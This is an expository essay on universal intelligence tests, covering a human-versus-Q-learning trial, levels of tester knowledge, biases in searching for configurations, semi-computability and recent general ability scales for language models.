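By then the two authors had used different interfaces for one task. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same exercises to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning program that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

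Each subject did seven exercises, in environments with three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved from cell to cell, each repeating the same fixed pattern of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see all the cells but had to work out which character was which, predict where Good was going and follow it. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 steps, with 350 steps in all, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. As in the anytime test, rewards ran from −1 to 1 and random moves earned 0 on average.

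People saw coloured squares and moved with a mouse. An upward arrow in a green circle stood for a positive reward and a downward arrow in a red circle for a negative one. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data and its rewards as numbers. The researchers gave Good and Evil neutral symbols because a skull and crossbones would have shown people, but not Q-learning, which character to avoid.

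People also got written instructions. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), these included the goal of collecting as many positive rewards as possible, the symbol that represented them, and the fact that speed did not count. The researchers helped Q-learning in a different way, by trying 400 combinations of its two settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and using the best combination in the trial.

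| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference between the scores of people and Q-learning was not statistically significant. Both did clearly better than chance and tended to score lower in more complex environments, so the exercises measured something. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the scores did not reflect the real difference between it and people.

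They thought the main fault was probably the choice of environments. Good and Evil did not react to the subject's actions, which ruled out rich interaction, and the selection favoured very simple patterns. The exercises gave people little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or use social skills. The tuning had favoured Q-learning, and the sample was small. They were not sure that harder or longer exercises would help people, who had found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

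The authors' view of what had failed changed over the next two years. In 2011 they wrote that a test that works for humans and machines separately may be unable to place both on one scale, and so fail to be universal. In the 2013 preprint, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that the trial had shown only that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly, not that it wasn't universal. They added that it had not adapted to the subject and had contained no noise. The later reading fits their definition, since the team did give one task to two very different agents. But it makes universality a modest achievement, because a universal test can still fail to distinguish a university lecturer from a simple program.

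The trial also leaves open how much the interface mattered. Each kind of agent used only one interface, so nobody can calculate from these results how much lower people would have scored with the string of characters, or how much higher with another design.

### The same interface for different tasks

Some recent tests of AI agents take the opposite approach and keep the interface as constant as possible while the task changes. The *ICLWorld* (2026) benchmark includes web applications, a computer desktop and a simulated robot, all shown in a browser. In each, the agent uses the same small set of tools to look at the screen, act on it, view a demonstration and report that it has finished. The designers switch off the agent's other built-in tools. They argue that differences in a model's performance between domains then reflect the tasks rather than the interface.

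That inference needs some care, because the two kinds of task use the browser differently. On the web an agent clicks, types and scrolls, while with the robot it watches camera views and operates the controls of each arm. A model with a lot of experience of web pages may find the first much easier. In Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's terms, a configuration can suit some tasks better than others, just as it can suit some agents better than others. *ICLWorld* partly accepts this, since it treats acting through such an interface as part of what it tests. Separating skill with the interface from skill at the robot tasks would require running the same tasks with the same model through a second interface, such as one that gave the positions of objects as numbers, and comparing the scores.

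## What limits the testing of an unknown agent

A tester who searches for the best timing and resolution already knows where the agent is, what it wants, and which screen or loudspeaker it attends to. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo removed these kinds of knowledge one at a time and arrived at five levels of universality. The table is based on their 2013 preprint. In the abstract of their 2014 paper, they base the levels on the same four things, except that "resolution" replaces configuration.

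| Level | Configuration | Milieu | Reward system | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known | known | known | known |
| 2 | unknown | known | known | known |
| 3 | unknown | unknown | known | known |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown | known |
| 5 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Real cases don't always fit one of the rows. For example, a cat may clearly be watching a screen but ignore every treat, so the tester knows the milieu but not the reward. The paper allows for such combinations and partial knowledge.

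### What the tester has to discover

At level 1, only the score is unknown, as when an adult takes a written IQ test in her own language. At level 2, the tester also has to find the right timing and resolution. For example, a chimpanzee may watch a screen and work for food, but nobody knows yet how long the numerals should stay on it.

At level 3, the tester can reward the agent but has no channel for the task. For example, a tester might know that a newly caught deep-sea animal readily eats shrimp, but not whether it responds to light, vibration or smell. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would try various channels and start with very easy tasks, because the agent may have to earn its first rewards by luck. An agent that acts at random will put two items in the right order half the time, but five items only once in 120 attempts on average. Once the agent gets rewards for particular actions, it may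 start to focus on the task. The right channel can be hard to guess. Predators and prey, for instance, exchange information through their positions and movements.

At level 4, the tester can see the agent react but doesn't know what it wants, so a failure may only mean that it doesn't care. The authors suggest learning its goals from its habits and from the changes it resists, as scientists do with animals and children do with insects. If a beetle always returns to the shade, shade might work as a reward. But this method assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. A beetle that keeps walking into a wall may like the wall or may be failing to get around it. So testers need some idea of the agent's ability before they can find a reward to use in measuring it.

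At level 5, the tester hasn't recognised the agent. Someone who studied ants one by one could miss an ability that only the colony has, and it is usually harder to find a reward and a channel for a colony than for an individual. Some researchers also regard very simple things as minimal agents, such as gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and gliders are patterns that travel across it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore suggest screening candidates in stages, to separate those that merely interact from those that are cognitive and, finally, those that are intelligent.

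### Signals from space

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is close to level 5, but with almost no chance of interaction. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of the "Wow!" signal, a possible message that Jerry Ehman detected in 1977. They propose judging such signals partly by their Kolmogorov complexity. A signal of very low complexity repeats itself, like the regular radio pulses from the stars called pulsars. A signal of very high complexity has no pattern, like background noise. Both kinds occur naturally, so neither is much evidence of intelligence. They expect a message to resemble language, with structure but without total repetition, and with later sections that depend on earlier ones.

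The last condition matters because a middling complexity can easily arise by accident. A recording of 500 bits of steady pulses followed by 500 bits of noise has a complexity of a little over 500 bits but contains no message. Very low or very high complexity doesn't rule out a sender. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so their complexity is very low, but a star that transmitted them would be hard to explain without an intelligent sender. An efficiently compressed message would look like noise, since compression removes the repetition that might reveal it. Finding a short program that prints a signal proves that its complexity is low, but such a program may exist even when a search fails to find it.

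Chris Wallace had considered an outgoing message that would explain arithmetic, then Turing machines, and eventually the Lyman series, a set of ultraviolet wavelengths that hydrogen emits. Such a message would need a lot of repetition because the sender can't see which parts the recipient has understood. One question and its answer would take a century if the recipient were 50 light-years away. A tester who can interact with an agent needs much less repetition.

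### Errors in both directions

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a universal test will tend to under-estimate an agent even after the tester has found the agent, a reward and a channel. The score is meant to be the agent's best over all configurations, but the tester may not have tried the configuration that produces it. They see the same bias in people's long history of under-estimating animals and other human cultures.

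But a search also pushes scores upward. Suppose a tester tries 20 configurations and the agent's true score is 0.50 in every one. Each measured score has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the tester keeps the highest score, it will be about 0.69 on average. With 100 configurations, it would be about 0.75. Using four times as many items in each configuration would halve the errors and lower the average for 20 configurations to about 0.59. The authors' formula avoids the problem only by letting testing time grow without limit.

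The two errors can occur together. If the agent would truly score 0.80 in a configuration that nobody tried, then 0.69 is higher than the true score of every configuration in the search but still lower than the agent's best true score.

To remove the upward error, the tester can use the first round only to choose a configuration, then retest the agent in that configuration with new items and report only the new score. In the example, this score would be 0.50 on average. Averaging the two rounds would leave half the error, and reusing the old items could preserve any luck the agent had with them.

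Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention over-estimation in a footnote, giving the example that people credit animals and machines with more intelligence when they look human. They consider such errors less frequent and add that a tester can always double-check once the agent, reward, milieu and resolution are fixed. Double-checking would also correct the error from picking the best score if the tester used new items and discarded the old result, but they specify neither there. After a proper retest, their original claim holds on average, because the new score is a fair estimate for one configuration and the agent's best can't be lower than its true score in that configuration.

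### Can anyone compute the score?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that evaluating intelligence in a universal setting is "at most, semi-computable". A quantity is semi-computable, in the sense relevant here, if a program can produce lower bounds that get ever closer to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest one is. A search for the best configuration seems to work like this. The best result found so far can only rise, and a tester who works through all the possibilities will eventually reach any given one. But the search never ends, because there are infinitely many configurations, environments, reward systems and possible agents.

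This argument also requires that the tester be able to approximate the score in each configuration from below. The formula defines that score as a limit over unlimited time, and scores can fall as well as rise on the way to a limit. For example, an agent could run a program in the background and answer every question correctly until the program halts and incorrectly from then on. Its average score approaches 1 if the program never halts and 0 if it does.

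If a tester could approximate this score from below for every such agent, the estimate would eventually rise above 0 only when the program never halts. If the program does halt, the tester would eventually find out by running it. The tester could therefore determine whether any program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. So the score can fail to be semi-computable even in a single configuration.

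The words "at most" allow for this, but the authors mention only the possibilities that the tester has not yet explored. Their argument would hold for a score that can never fall, such as the difficulty of the hardest task the agent has solved so far.

They add that limits on resources could make the score computable. If the list of configurations is finite and each gets a fixed time, the tester can try them all. Limits on the agent help when time is unlimited. If the agent and the test together have 50 bits of memory and nothing random interferes, they have at most 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) joint states. They must return to an earlier state within that many steps, and then they repeat the same cycle forever. The average over that cycle is the exact long-run score.

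At a million steps a second, this could take about 36 years, so a computable score may still be impractical. The score is also only the best within the chosen limits, and an agent too slow for them will get zero.

### When the test becomes a lesson

A long search may also change the agent. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 in the first configuration and improves by 0.02 with each test, whatever the configuration. On the twentieth test it scores 0.78, and the tester wrongly concludes that the last configuration suits it best. A retest with fresh items won't reveal the mistake, because the agent has kept what it learned.

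Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that such a test mixes actual ability with potential ability. The 0.40 measures what the agent could do when it arrived, and the 0.78 what it could do after 19 rounds of practice. They base the warning on training sequences, but a test is very unlikely to contain a suitable one by chance, so ordinary practice seems the greater danger.

They note that the problem can disappear for artificial agents that a tester can reset at every step. A program restored from a saved copy starts each configuration with the same knowledge, so the order doesn't matter. The reset has to cover everything the program can use, including notes it has left in outside files. Each time slot also has to be long enough for the program to get used to the interface again. With chimpanzees, a tester could instead give each configuration to a different animal, but would then have to separate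 the effect of the configuration from the differences between the animals.

### Why not use an intelligent examiner?

An intelligent examiner might choose what to try next better than a fixed rule would. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that such "intelligent intelligence tests" are old. In an interview, one person judges another, and the Turing test has two intelligent participants evaluate a third. They accept that a more intelligent examiner may be more effective, and that a superintelligent one might learn the best ways of testing as people discover them. But such an examiner may follow no clear procedure and may not be fair or objective. They therefore prefer a highly adaptive test that follows a formal, standardised procedure, though they admit that the line between adaptability and intelligence is subtle.

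A standard procedure lets a second tester repeat the test and makes the scores of different agents comparable. But discovering a new channel often takes imagination, which a standard procedure lacks. People realised that Kate Allatt could spell out words by blinking, which a list of standard interfaces might not have included. An intelligent examiner could look for the channel and the reward, and a fixed procedure could then produce the score from fresh items. This would keep the examiner's opinion of the agent out of the score, but an agent would still be at a disadvantage if its examiner gave up too soon.

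### From a universal test to general scales

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that, for all possible agents in the physical world, a fully universal test that works in a reasonable time is "just a theoretical idea". They still thought universal tests were possible for simpler environments, such as the Game of Life and other cellular automata, or where the tester has some of the knowledge in the table. In their 2014 abstract, they call universal tests a progressive goal rather than an absolute one.

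They saw a practical need in games and social networks, where people and programs meet without knowing what the others are. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, asked whether one could judge such users without testing them. He cited a study that had predicted people's intelligence from their online "Likes", with a correlation of 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Likes for "Science" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. But a program could add "Science" to its profile, copy pieces of human behaviour or ask people what to say. A tester would also first need reliable scores for some of the programs, and methods for producing those were still at an early stage. Social networks lack the rewards that a game has, because people use them for fun or company. Games have rewards, but one game is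 a poor guide to general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo could not say whether the approach would ever work.

By 2017, Hernández-Orallo thought that universal tests would be "very inefficient" for humans, animals and machines about which the tester already has some information. He still wanted them for completely anonymous subjects, and for disproving false claims about how tasks relate to abilities in general. For everything else, a common measure had become more important to him than a common test. He compared tests to thermometers. A medical thermometer would melt in lava, so a volcano needs a different one, but both measure temperature. He had already allowed for non-universal tests in *AI Evaluation*, since they can be more efficient.

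Hernández-Orallo's recent work on language models follows this approach. He co-wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* later published in April 2026. The paper rates questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success.

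In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use the scales to explain why one DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but only 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 on that scale, while OlymMATH Hard requires around 4 or 5 on several reasoning scales. The ratings also help to predict individual answers. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor trained on the ratings identified the one the model got right about 84% of the time. On benchmarks left out of its training, it did so about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

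The scales keep several parts of the earlier project. They describe abilities instead of success on particular tasks, and a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test, which answers the objection that machines have no reference population. Zhou and colleagues started from a catalogue of abilities meant to cover any natural or artificial intelligence, and in their supplement they trace it to research on humans, animals and AI. The scales also separate reasoning from other things that make a question hard. If a model gets each of ten sums right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, although grouping them doesn't make any of the sums harder.

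But Kolmogorov complexity no longer determines difficulty. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4, and one in 100 at level 3. The units of the new scales thus depend on a human population again, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had objected to in IQ tests. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such catalogue depends on culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it.

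*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's authors, calls the abilities "general (universal)", but the test is much less universal than the one proposed in 2010. Every question is text, the set of questions is fixed, and nobody searches for a better interface, which puts the test at level 1 in the table. The team left out robots and abilities such as navigation, and it had very few good questions at level 5 or above. To place a chimpanzee on the scale for quantitative reasoning, somebody would first have to find a way to ask the questions without words.
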